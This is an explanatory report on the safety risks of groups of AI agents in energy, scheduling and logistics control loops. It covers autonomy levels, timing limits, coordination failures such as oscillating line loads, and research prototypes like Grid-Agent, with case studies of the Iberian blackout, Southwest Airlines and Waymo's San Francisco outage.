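# Safety risks of multi-agent AI systems in scheduling, energy and logistics

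## What does it mean to put several AI agents in a control loop?

A control loop is the repeated cycle of measuring a system, deciding what to do, acting on it and measuring again. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, lists its parts as sensors, a controller that uses their readings and target values (set points), and actuators such as valves, breakers and motors. A home thermostat is a simple example. Power networks, factories, hospitals and warehouses run on larger control loops, and people make the decisions in many of them. For example, a grid operator chooses which generators to run, a ward manager fills shifts, and a buyer orders stock. Operators are now trying out groups of AI agents to make such decisions, and in some places already use them. Making such a group safe takes more than checking that each agent works well, because each agent's actions change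 the situation the others face.

In this setting, an agent is software that observes a situation, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same definition. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when their actions or messages affect one another, so they need not exchange messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes agents that only read and write the same files, and agents in a power network can affect one another through the wires.

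A town might have a gas generator, some solar panels, a large battery and one power line to the national grid. A forecasting agent predicts demand and sunshine for the next few hours. A dispatch agent uses that forecast to set the generator's output and the amount of power to import. Dispatch means deciding which generator, vehicle, machine or worker does what, and when. A battery agent decides when to charge and discharge. If the battery agent starts charging at six o'clock, the town draws more power, the dispatch agent's next reading changes, and the forecasting agent's records now include a rise in demand caused by the battery rather than by households.

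*EnergyTwin* (2025) simulates a similar arrangement on a campus network, with one agent per energy resource, forecasts and a planner. With the planner, the battery was more than half full in 71 per cent of time steps, compared with 18 per cent under a short-sighted rule. This is only one simulated scenario, but it gives an idea of what the arrangement is for.

### What does the choosing

Three different kinds of software are called agents. The first is an optimisation program, which takes a mathematical description of the problem (costs, demands, limits) and searches for the cheapest plan that fits. Its plans are only as good as that description. If the description omits that a generator needs an hour to warm up, the program can schedule the generator to start in a minute.

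Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a function that turns readings directly into an action. It does this by trial and error, usually in a simulator that scores each outcome. *A Quantum-Assisted Agentic Distributed Artificial Intelligence Framework for Deadline-Bounded Orchestration* (2026) notes that the policies in one such scheme for groups of small power networks run fast but are hard to train and interpret.

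An LLM agent puts a large language model in a loop: the model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and plans again. Unlike the other two kinds, it can work from an outage report or a market manual, but the model calculates power flows poorly. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that nothing inside the model enforces physical law, and that it presents right and wrong figures in the same confident prose. In their test on charging electric cars, a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as an agent that used an optimisation program for the calculations. The agents in *GridMind* (2025) also rely on separate software, calling a solver to compute the flow on each line. On test networks of 14 to 300 nodes, the quality of their answers held steady across language models, while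 response times varied considerably.

An "LLM agent" in the power literature is often a language model that decides which calculation to run and older software that runs it. A single system can mix all three kinds. The town might have a trained forecaster, an LLM agent that handles dispatch by calling an optimiser, and a learned policy that controls the battery.

### Who decides, and with whose permission

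The simplest way to organise agents is to have one coordinator receive every request and make every decision. In the town, the dispatch agent would then command the battery as well as the generator. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) gives the usual trade-off: a central agent can optimise the whole system, but everything stops if it fails. The agents below a coordinator also generally lack a view of the full task, as Reid and colleagues note in their 2025 report, so they are badly placed to catch its mistakes.

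A peer-to-peer team has no agent in charge. The dispatch and battery agents decide separately and may or may not exchange messages. Such a team can keep working if it loses a member, but getting coherent behaviour from it becomes harder as it grows. A hierarchy falls between central control and a peer-to-peer team, and grids already work this way. In Moore's example, neighbourhood agents run local solar panels and batteries and send forecasts to a city agent, which sends back prices or limits on demand. The city agent plans a day ahead, while the neighbourhood agents adjust from moment to moment.

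Deliberately built teams of LLM agents are still new. Reid and colleagues consulted companies mostly in finance, insurance and online marketplaces for their 2026 report, and found that few had connected their agents on purpose.

The system's structure determines which agent decides. How much that agent can do without a human is a separate choice. At the lowest level of autonomy, the agent only gives advice. For example, a dispatch agent proposes an output and an operator types it in. At the next level, the agent prepares the command and a person must approve it. At the highest level, the agent acts directly. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), which deals with critical infrastructure, divides direct action into two cases. In one, a person watches and can take back control, and in the other, the system runs without routine human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines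 five levels, and at the highest the user has only an emergency off switch. It also raises the question of how to keep people from approving everything without looking when their approval is required.

An agent's skill does not settle how much it should be allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) emphasizes whether an action is reversible. A programmer can undo a coding agent's change to a file store, but nobody can undo a command already carried out in a chemical plant. Power networks involve both kinds of action. An operator can reverse a battery's charging in the next cycle, whereas disconnecting a hospital causes harm immediately.

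With several agents, it is harder to tell how much control each one has. The town's forecasting agent only gives advice. But if its forecast goes straight to a dispatch agent that acts directly, the forecast changes the generator's output without a person's approval.

### How much time there is

Some decisions cannot wait for approval, or for a language model.

| Task | Time available | Large language model | Person |
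|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty transformer | 33–50 milliseconds | Too slow | Too slow |
| Stopping a fall in grid frequency | Seconds to a minute | Too slow to rely on | Too slow |
| Minute-to-minute balancing | 1–10 minutes | Can adjust settings | Can make some adjustments |
| Dispatch and reserves | 10 minutes to hours | Yes | Yes |
| Staff rosters and stock orders | Hours to days | Yes | Yes |

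The top row covers protective relays, which detect a fault and cut off the damaged part. *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays* (2026) gives a power transformer's relay two to three cycles of alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds at 60 cycles a second. A language model of 30 to 70 billion parameters on one high-end chip takes from 200 milliseconds to several seconds per reply, according to *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), and an agent usually needs several replies. Smaller models are faster. The relay study's compact language model flagged cyberattacks in about a third of a cycle. In *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026), a small neural network classified faults in about seven millionths of a second, excluding the time to collect and transmit the measurements. But these small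 models only label signals and do not plan anything.

The next three rows follow the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America. Frequency is the speed at which all the generators on a grid turn together, which is 60 cycles a second in North America. It falls when demand exceeds supply. Governors, the speed controls on generators, respond within milliseconds to seconds, long before anyone in a control room could. Over the following minutes, automatic signals and human dispatchers bring the grid back into balance.

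Language models start to be fast enough when a control loop allows minutes for each decision, though not always. In *One Request, Multiple Experts* (2025), several language models working together took 31 to 93 seconds on average, depending on the kind of request. That delay hardly matters in local distribution networks, which issue commands about every 15 minutes. In a task with a one-minute deadline, it would use up most or all of the time.

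One way around the problem is to keep the language model out of the fast loop. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, describe a conventional controller that acts every few milliseconds and a language model that changes its settings every few seconds or minutes. In simplified form, the action at time t is u(t) = κ(x(t); θ), where x(t) is the latest measurement, κ is the fast control rule and θ is the settings from the model's last completed reply. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps using the old θ. If a call succeeds, the new θ is still based on measurements taken before the model began its reply, so it is always slightly out of date. Du and Chan call the lack of formal stability proofs for such systems the field's central open problem.

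With rosters and stock orders, there is time for a model to propose a decision and a person to check it. But a group of agents can produce two hundred orders in a morning, and a planner who could spend an hour checking one order cannot do that for all of them.

### Limits and costs

A plan can be needlessly expensive, such as when a generator runs although imports were cheaper, or a warehouse holds a week too much stock. Breaking a limit is a different kind of failure. A power line has a rating, the load it can carry without overheating and sagging. Voltage and frequency must stay within bands that equipment can tolerate. A hospital ward needs a minimum number of qualified staff, and vehicles must keep a safe distance from one another. A stock shortage can be either kind of failure, since it only loses sales if the item is a garden chair but endangers patients if it is a critical drug.

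Some of this is law for the grid. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) counts a transmission system as in its normal state only when voltage, power flows and frequency are all within their limits. Grid operators also plan for the system to survive the loss of any one component, which engineers call the N-1 rule. Suppose the town had two lines to the grid, each rated at 10 megawatts and each carrying 6. Every meter reading would be within limits. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry 12, so the network would already be breaking the N-1 rule.

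An optimisation program looks for the plan u with the lowest cost C(u), subject to a condition such as "flow on the line ≤ 10 MW". It rejects any plan that violates the condition, however low its cost. If the designer instead replaces the condition with a penalty and minimises C(u) + p × (megawatts above 10), the program will overload the line whenever a megawatt of overload saves more than p. Designers of reinforcement learning often build limits into the score this way, so a policy with an excellent average score may still occasionally break a limit. *Assured autonomy* (2025) objects that good average performance is not enough for grid operators, because supply must equal demand and flows must stay within limits at all times.

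Some breaches cause damage faster than others. Violating an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit could set off cascading outages, and under NERC's definition, reproduced on the ps-wiki page *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit*, such a violation may last at most 30 minutes. That is long enough for a person to step in, provided the agents have not made several more changes in the meantime.

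### Two sound agents and one overloaded line

A group of agents may break limits that each agent respects when tested alone. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", and they list six ways in which a group can fail. Simple arithmetic is enough to produce such a failure.

In the earlier example, the town's single line is rated at 10 megawatts and now carries 11. The dispatch agent and the battery agent follow the same sensible rule of holding imports at 9.5. Each supplies more power locally when imports are above that figure, and less when they are below it, since imported power is cheap and a charged battery is worth having. Either agent alone would add 1.5 megawatts, bring the line to 9.5 and stop. But both act on the same reading, so together they add 3 and the line drops to 8. At the next reading, each finds 1.5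 megawatts of room and cuts its supply by that amount. The line returns to 11, above its rating, and the cycle repeats for as long as the agents run.

If N agents each correct a share k of the error, the error after every round is (1 − Nk) times what it was before. With k = 1, one agent removes the error in a single step, two agents reverse its sign every round, and three reverse and double it, so that the load on the line goes from 11 megawatts to 6.5 and then to 15.5. The error shrinks toward zero only if Nk is between 0 and 2. Setting k to one half removes the error in one step for two agents, but if the battery agent then drops out, the dispatch agent's first correction lowers the load only to 10.25 megawatts, which is still over the line's rating. Testing one agent alone would not reveal this problem, because the right k depends on how many others are acting. Having the agents take turns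 would also help, as long as each had a fresh reading before it acted.

Power engineers faced the same problem long before AI. *Governor Control*, a post on an engineers' forum, explains that if two generators on one small grid are each set to hold the frequency exactly, they will usually work against each other and make it oscillate wildly. Engineers normally let one generator hold the frequency and give the others "droop", which makes each respond only in proportion to the frequency error. NERC notes that with the typical setting, a generator would use its full output only if the frequency were off by 3 cycles a second. If the frequency falls, the generators' governors stop the fall, and a slower control brings it back to 60 cycles a second.

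## Why are operators giving planning and dispatch to groups of agents?

The load on the town's line would stop swinging if one program controlled both the generator and the battery. An operator who divides the work among several agents gives up that simplicity. The usual reasons are that there are too many devices, different firms hold the information, plans go out of date and experienced staff are scarce. Most of these are good reasons to automate, but fewer are reasons to use several agents rather than one.

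### Too many devices for one planner

If the town's network had eight switches, each either open or closed, there would be 256 possible settings. With forty switches, there would be about a trillion. To judge a setting, a planner needs a power-flow calculation, which gives the flow on every line and the voltage at every node. Batteries and generators add quantities that can take any value within a range. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) gives this complexity as a reason to look beyond conventional optimisation. The full problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

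Dividing the problem helps a great deal if the parts barely affect one another. If forty on/off switches are split into five independent neighbourhoods of eight, there are 5 × 256 = 1,280 settings to check instead of about a trillion. But if the neighbourhoods share a line, someone has to coordinate them. Moore describes the contract net protocol, a 1980 method in which a manager announces a task, other agents bid for it and the best bidder gets it. In a fleet of delivery vans, each van's agent would work out the cost of an extra stop, and the manager would compare a few numbers without knowing every route.

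However, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and large US grid operators already use central optimisation programs to schedule hundreds of generators a day ahead. A growing number of devices is a reason to split up a calculation, but that doesn't mean each part needs an agent with its own goal.

The burden on people is easier to document. California ISO runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability in much of the western United States. Owners of power plants and lines must ask it before taking equipment out of service. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that California ISO receives more than 500 such requests for generation and 200 for transmission every day, and that about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing a day's outages takes roughly 40 hours of staff time, or about three and a half minutes per request. Khuhro is an executive at OATI,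 which built the AI system that now helps with this work.

### Split information and authority

A utility may want a large data centre to use less power during a heatwave. The utility knows which lines are close to their limits, and the data centre knows which computing jobs can wait. Neither wants to hand control to the other. In Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, an executive at Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility that supplies 58 data centres, insists that if a data centre wants a faster connection and extra capacity, the utility must have full control of the breaker that can disconnect it. An expert at EPRI, the US utilities' research institute, answers that data centres find this hard to accept because they need to reduce load gradually to protect their hardware.

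The company Emerald AI makes software that manages cuts in a data centre's power use when a utility requests them. The utility and the data centre agree in advance on the size, notice period, frequency and length of any cut, and the data centre sets minimums that protect its critical work. When the utility sends a request, the software works out how to meet it, for example by slowing or pausing the training of AI models. In a British test, the software cut an AI load by more than a third in under a minute.

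The best reason for having more than one agent is that separate organisations, such as a shipper, a haulier and a port, have their own property and interests. Each will run its own software, and a single coordinator would need powers that none of them wants to grant.

Within one firm the argument is weaker, because management could order departments to share data, though they often don't. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, summarises a meeting of some 70 executives and engineers from utilities, technology companies and system operators, who named fragmented data as one of the biggest barriers to using AI. Adding agents doesn't remove that barrier, because an agent that reads only the maintenance database will still miss what is in the operations database. At the panel that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National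 Laboratory (PNNL) warned that stale or poorly managed data could lead agents to wrong answers and potentially to cascading failures. PNNL's remedy is a shared vocabulary for grid data, which would help a single agent as much as a team.

### Plans that go stale, and the people who redo them

Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, told reporters that a one-degree error in its temperature forecast can throw off its demand forecast by about 100 megawatts. On a very hot or cold day, buying emergency power to cover the gap could cost up to $100,000 an hour. Utility Dive reports that the utility has turned to a Google weather model to reduce the error, which doesn't require a team of agents. It also plans to have AI agents carry out multi-step processes on their own, but declined to say which ones.

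Local agents can respond to a local change faster because they don't have to wait for a distant coordinator, and they can still respond if the connection to it fails. But each time one agent revises its plan, it may invalidate the assumptions behind its neighbours' plans. Faster replanning by each agent can therefore make the agents' plans less consistent with one another.

The evidence on staffing is thinner. EPRI's Vikas Singhvi told the panel that control-room operators face more data and scenarios, often with less experience of unfamiliar conditions. That supports giving them help, but one good assistant might be enough. A team of agents also creates work for the same scarce people, because someone who understands the grid has to check its proposals.

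### Agents that arrive one department at a time

Sometimes a multi-agent system forms without anyone deciding to build one. A hospital's surgical department might buy an agent to schedule operations, the wards another to fill shifts, and the supply office a third to order stock. If the first agent moves six operations to Thursday, the hospital needs more nurses and supplies that day. The three agents affect one another through the beds, staff and supplies they share, although each department tested and approved only its own agent.

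Sean Burri, an engineer at the US utility Dominion Energy, writes in an opinion piece for Utility Dive that many utilities keep separate databases for operations, maintenance and customer service. In Burri's experience, executives may buy algorithms without reorganising the work around them, which produces "isolated islands of automation". In a survey of 2,317 security professionals by the security firm Netwrix, about three-quarters of organisations were not fully overseeing what their AI tools' accounts did. Netwrix sells products for managing such accounts, and its survey covered 60 industries, so the figure is only a rough guide to utilities or hospitals.

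Regulators lack a full picture too. In September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, because "the actual extent and scope" of those uses remained unclear. Without such a list, it is hard to tell which systems act on the same equipment. None of this evidence documents a collision between departments' agents, so the accidental multi-agent system is, for now, a well-founded worry more than an observed pattern.

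### What is running in 2026

| Case | What the software does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| California ISO outage review | Several agents check requests and flag problems | Adviser to staff |
| Emerald AI at data centres | Reduces computing load at a utility's request | Pilot |
| Santee Cooper | Forecasts weather and demand | Adviser to staff; stage of its other agents undisclosed |
| Genesis Mission grid projects | Simulate scenarios and support planning | Research |
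| GridMind and Grid-Agent | Analyse or repair simulated networks | Research prototypes |
| Amazon warehouse robots | One AI model directs robot traffic | Direct control |
| C.H. Robinson freight | Agents quote prices and process orders | Direct control of routine transactions |

California ISO has the clearest example of a working team of agents in the power sector. One agent reviews the next day's outage requests each night, another answers questions about procedures and cites its sources, and a third watches critical outages for new problems. A coordinating program passes context among them. By Khuhro's account, the nightly review covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the decision. The system began as a pilot, and in Industrial News' *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*, the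 grid operator's technology chief spoke of better awareness of the grid and more time for other tasks. Khuhro gives no figures for missed problems or false alarms, which would be better measures of safety than the time saved.

Other utilities mostly use AI for narrower jobs. Con Edison in New York uses it for customer service and equipment inspections, and the New York Power Authority uses it to examine drone data on vegetation. PJM, the largest US grid operator, and Duke Energy use it to speed up parts of the process for connecting new power plants, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. None of these uses involves a group of agents dispatching power. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities' difficulty in auditing AI outputs holds back wider use. Advocates cited in *AI could make power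 grid more efficient* (Colman, 2026) say that regulators' history of rejecting new tools also holds it back.

The US government is paying for more ambitious work through the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up research with AI. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) puts the first round at nearly 300 projects across all fields. *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* (U.S. Department of Energy) sets targets for the grid of making decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving cost and reliability by at least 10 per cent. The first-phase teams are at an early stage and will design and demonstrate research methods and test whether AI improves them (PNNL, 2026). According to Georgia Tech, selection for an award does not yet guarantee the money.

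Most of the grid projects concern planning. A team led by Arizona State University will build a tool to assess thousands of scenarios of demand, new technology and extreme weather, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026). A larger project has $14.2 million over three years for an AI model that simulates what happens when new loads join the grid. It aims to run a billion scenarios in 24 hours, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*. Agents could later use such a fast simulator to test actions before taking them, but it doesn't operate anything itself.

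A project at the University of Utah's SCI Institute comes closer to a group of agents in a control loop. The institute describes one agent that estimates the cost of each data-centre job, one that chooses actions within set constraints and one that models possible grid conditions. A coordinator would retrain all three on the results of their actions. Retraining could improve the agents, but the system may behave differently a few months after an operator approves it.

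Logistics operators have gone further towards direct control, and in warehouses they have done so by centralising. In 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot and that a new AI model, DeepFleet, would direct the robots' traffic and, by Amazon's own estimate, cut their travel time by a tenth. Amazon owns the robots, the floor and the orders, so it can give one system information about all of them.

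In freight, which involves many separate firms, the US broker C.H. Robinson reported in 2025 that its AI agents had carried out more than three million shipping tasks, such as quoting prices and processing orders. This count shows that the agents are in use but doesn't measure how often they make mistakes. Operators are more conservative with staff rosters. Airlines, for example, have used optimisation programs to schedule crews for decades. The reported savings from using teams of language models to order stock come largely from the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain.

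### How Grid-Agent repairs a network

Grid-Agent is a useful test of the case for using teams of agents because Zhang and colleagues gave each of its five agents a separate job. The first reads the state of a simulated network and lists every violation, meaning a voltage outside its allowed range, a line loaded above its rating or a node cut off from supply. A planning agent, which runs on a large language model, then proposes a series of actions. It is instructed to try switching lines first, then to add and run batteries, and to cut customers' demand only as a last resort.

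A third agent applies the plan to a copy of the network. The validation agent recalculates the power flows and checks for remaining or new violations. If the plan has not helped, the system restores the earlier state and the planner tries again. Once a plan works, the fifth agent writes an explanation.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with six language models on networks of up to 69 nodes, with as many as 29 violations at once. Four models fixed the violations in every scenario, and the two smallest did so in 63 and 44 per cent of them. The weakest hardly ever cut demand, which some scenarios required, and this may explain some of its failures. The fastest model averaged under six seconds and the two largest over 16 seconds, which is fast enough for dispatch decisions that allow ten minutes or more. All six models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

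The simulator makes the job easier in one respect. The planner can instantly add batteries, up to a fixed number, at nodes of its choice, whereas a real control room can only use batteries that are already installed.

### The case for a single program

Zhang and colleagues describe Grid-Agent as better than baseline approaches, but their experiments compare language models only with one another. They leave the comparison with conventional optimisers to future work. The agents might not outperform those optimisers, because the test networks have only three to nine controllable elements. If all nine were switches, there would be 512 possible settings, and an ordinary computer could run a power-flow calculation for each. Battery placement and demand cuts add further choices, but existing solvers can easily handle problems of this size.

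Solvers can also show how close their plans are to the best possible one. Suppose a solver's best plan costs $100,000 and it has proved that no plan can cost less than $99,500. That plan then costs at most $500 more than the cheapest possible plan. If no plan satisfies all the limits, many solvers can prove that as well. Grid-Agent's validation agent can confirm that a plan clears the violations in the simulator, but not that the plan cuts off as few customers as possible. When the planner fails, the operator can't tell from the failure whether a solution existed.

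These guarantees apply only to the problem as formulated, and some solvers struggle to solve the full nonlinear equations. Zhang and colleagues also note that operators' rules of thumb are hard to express in rigid mathematical form. This is a fair reason to include a language model somewhere in the system, but it doesn't justify using five agents.

A single agent often matches a team of copies of itself, because the copies have the same knowledge and blind spots. Grid-Agent's safety check is useful because of the power-flow calculation, which would catch the same overloaded line if one agent did all the planning and ran the check itself. Zhang and colleagues did not test this single-agent version. Separate agents make more sense if they have different information, tools or permissions, such as a validator that can block an action but can't propose one.

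### Language models in front, solvers behind

Designers often combine the two approaches. A language model reads the request and writes it as a problem for a solver, the solver does the arithmetic, and the model explains the result. *GridMind*, which Argonne National Laboratory is developing for the Genesis Mission, follows this pattern. One of its agents handles power scheduling, and another uses weather forecasts to simulate hurricanes and find equipment that might fail. The agents in PNNL's similar design call conventional power-flow solvers and rerun the check for component failures on any action they recommend.

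In the town, an engineer might type, "Keep the battery at least 30 per cent full after six, in case the hospital needs it." If B is the battery's capacity and b(t) its charge at hour t, the language model should add the condition b(t) ≥ 0.3B for every t from 18 onwards. The solver then finds the cheapest plan that meets this and all the existing conditions.

The translation is now the weak point. If the model writes 0.03 instead of 0.3, the solver will return the cheapest plan for a nearly empty battery and correctly prove it optimal, but for the wrong problem. A power-flow check won't catch the mistake either, because a nearly empty battery doesn't violate any limits on the wires. Someone has to compare the condition with the request, ideally before the solver runs.

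Solvers also don't ensure that several agents' plans are compatible. Suppose the town's other users need 7 megawatts from a line rated at 10. The battery agent's solver finds that charging at 3 megawatts is cheapest and uses exactly the capacity that is left. The dispatch agent runs its own solver on the assumption that the battery is idle, and turns down the generator so that the town imports 3 megawatts more. Each plan is optimal and within the limit under its own assumptions, but together they put 13 megawatts on the line.

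## What does a failure cost, and have AI agents caused one?

If the town's overloaded line shuts off, some households may spend an evening without power. Failures in bigger systems can cost billions. Four well-documented cases show the scale, though no group of LLM agents caused any of them. They are still a fair guide to what such a group could trigger, because much of the damage came from the way grids and airlines react to a first fault, whatever its source.

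| Event | Duration | People affected | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Up to 16 hours | Nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal | About €1.6 billion in Spain |
| Texas power crisis, February 2021 | Up to four days | More than 4.5 million | $80–130 billion, including freeze damage |
| Southwest Airlines, December 2022 | Christmas into the New Year | More than 2 million | About $1.2 billion to the airline |
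| UK flight planning, August 2023 | Seven hours of flight restrictions, then days of disruption | More than 700,000 | £75–100 million |

The Spanish estimate comes from the business federation CEOE and the Texan one from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Both are rough.

### Two power failures

Many power plants help hold the grid's voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing work. When one of these plants disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power and the voltage can rise. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by investigators from Europe's grid operators and regulators, describes the consequences in Spain on 28 April 2025. At 12:32:57, Spain lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada. Nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that 928 megawatts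 disconnected across five provinces. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and the Iberian Peninsula's grid was collapsing.

Those three losses total 2,010 megawatts, about 8 per cent of what Spain was using, which the trade publication Digital Substation puts at 25,638 megawatts. Each generator's protection switched it off because the voltage was too high, and each shutdown pushed the voltage higher for the others. The panel also found that many protection settings didn't match the rules or the needs of the grid, so this wasn't purely a case of sound parts failing together.

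Earlier that day, operators had used agreed measures to damp an oscillation on the grid, which worked but also raised the voltage. Staff manually switched the shunt reactors, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32, about 42 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was still disconnected, and nobody had time to connect it. Automatic cuts to customers' supply began but could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. The panel named no single cause. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, and news agencies reported at least five deaths in Spain that may be linked to the outage.

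The Texas crisis began with a power shortage when cold weather froze equipment at power plants and reduced their gas supply, according to a joint inquiry by NERC and the federal energy regulator FERC. The grid operator ordered power cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts to avoid a complete collapse. Some of those cuts hit the gas wells and processing plants that supplied the power plants, which made the fuel shortage worse. State health officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold.

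### A flight plan and a winter storm

Britain's air traffic service, NATS, uses a program to turn airlines' flight plans into the data that controllers see. On 28 August 2023 the program received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traced the failure to the code DVL, which stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program took DVL as the point where the flight would leave British airspace, but the plan meant Devil's Lake, so the flight appeared to leave British airspace before entering it.

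The program shut itself down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. A backup took over, read the same plan and shut down too. The sequence took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. A second copy of an AI agent, used to check the first, could fail in the same way.

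Staff then had to type in plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800. Recovery was slow because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue and shut the program down again at every reconnection. It was a public holiday, so the engineer who could do a full restart had to travel in, which took an hour and a half. More than four hours passed before anyone called the manufacturer, whose engineers estimate they found the solution within 30 minutes. The panel reported no safety incidents, and the shutdown protected controllers from bad data. However, about 300,000 travellers had their flights cancelled, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Aviation regulator publishes Independent Review*.

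In December 2022, a winter storm disrupted airlines across the United States. FlightGlobal reported that other airlines recovered quickly while Southwest's crew scheduling broke down. A cancelled flight leaves its pilots and attendants in the wrong city, so the next day's flight may have an aircraft but no crew, even in good weather. To repair the schedule, an airline has to know where everyone is and how many more hours each person may legally work, and every new cancellation changes that information. The Spokesman-Review's *‘We messed up’ in holiday travel meltdown* describes outdated software and days of struggling to assign crews to aircraft.

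Southwest and its pilots' union disagree about the root cause. Southwest's chief operating officer told senators that the airline lacked resilience in winter operations. The union, the Southwest Airlines Pilots Association, blamed poor preparation for the storm, a failure to modernise crew management and its software, and the company's leadership.

Southwest Airlines cancelled 16,900 flights over the 2022 holidays, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). The department penalized the airline $140 million for how it treated passengers, many of whom got a busy signal when they called for help. The disruption itself cost the airline more. Southwest's *4th Quarter 2022 Financial Results* put the pre-tax damage at about $800 million, and its *1st Quarter 2023 Financial Results* added $380 million, mostly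 because holidaymakers' return trips were cancelled and fewer people booked for January and February.

### Why the cost grows faster than the fault

Spare capacity absorbs small faults with almost no harm, but larger faults can cause disproportionate shortfalls. Suppose a grid has 500 megawatts in reserve. If it loses a 600-megawatt plant, it is 100 megawatts short. If it loses 1,200 megawatts, it is 700 short, so doubling the fault makes the shortfall seven times as large.

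The parts of a network also depend on one another. Say that every megawatt lost knocks out a further f megawatts, each of which does the same. An initial loss of s megawatts then grows to s + fs + f²s + ..., which equals s/(1 − f) if f is below 1. At f = 0.5 the final loss is twice the initial one, and at f = 0.9 it is ten times as large. If f is 1 or more, the cascade continues until nothing is left to disconnect or something breaks the chain. In practice, f tends to rise as a network nears its limits, so a fault that is harmless under light load may be ruinous under heavy load.

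Recovering from a blackout adds to its cost because operators can't switch the whole network back on at once. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with the few that can start unaided, use them to energise nearby lines, and reconnect customers in small steps to keep supply and demand equal. They join two restarted areas only after matching their voltage and frequency. An agent that reconnected a whole city early, because its residents had waited longest, could cause another blackout.

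A scheduling agent rewarded for keeping every slot full improves the figures on ordinary days but makes recovery from a closure much slower, because the time needed to clear a backlog is the backlog divided by the spare capacity. If a clinic with 105 appointments and 100 new patients a day closes for one day, it needs 20 days to clear the backlog. With 101 appointments a day, it would need 100 days.

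### Pricing a power cut

The value of lost load is the monetary value of electricity that customers wanted but did not get, usually given per megawatt-hour. Economists often estimate it by asking people what they would pay to avoid a power cut, or what compensation they would accept for one. In a 2013 study for the British government and the energy regulator Ofgem, the consultancy London Economics estimated it at £16,940 per megawatt-hour for households and small businesses at peak times on winter weekdays.

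The cost of a cut is its size times its length times this value. For 500 megawatts over four hours:

500 MW × 4 h × £16,940 per MWh = £33.9 million

At a wholesale price of £100 per megawatt-hour, the missing electricity itself would have sold for £200,000.

The formula works best for short cuts of moderate size. It applies the same hourly cost to the fourth day as to the first ten minutes, though by the fourth day in Texas pipes had burst and people had died of cold. Because it uses an average, it also values electricity for a shop window the same as electricity for a ventilator. The formula is still useful for setting an optimiser's penalty for cutting supply. A penalty of £1,000 per megawatt-hour, for example, would be only about a seventeenth of the London Economics figure.

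### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Asking whether a single agent would have failed in the same situation helps distinguish a failure of interaction from a fault in one system. The most informative case so far involves the robotaxi company Waymo. Its cars each observe, decide and act, and they share streets and a pool of human helpers, though they aren't LLM agents dispatching power.

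On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the outage produced a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. A Waymo manager told a city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco that the cars coped well at first, but that by evening the requests had built up and cars stood at intersections waiting for answers.

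Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. The local transport agency SFCTA and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area. If so, each car stopped about twice on average.

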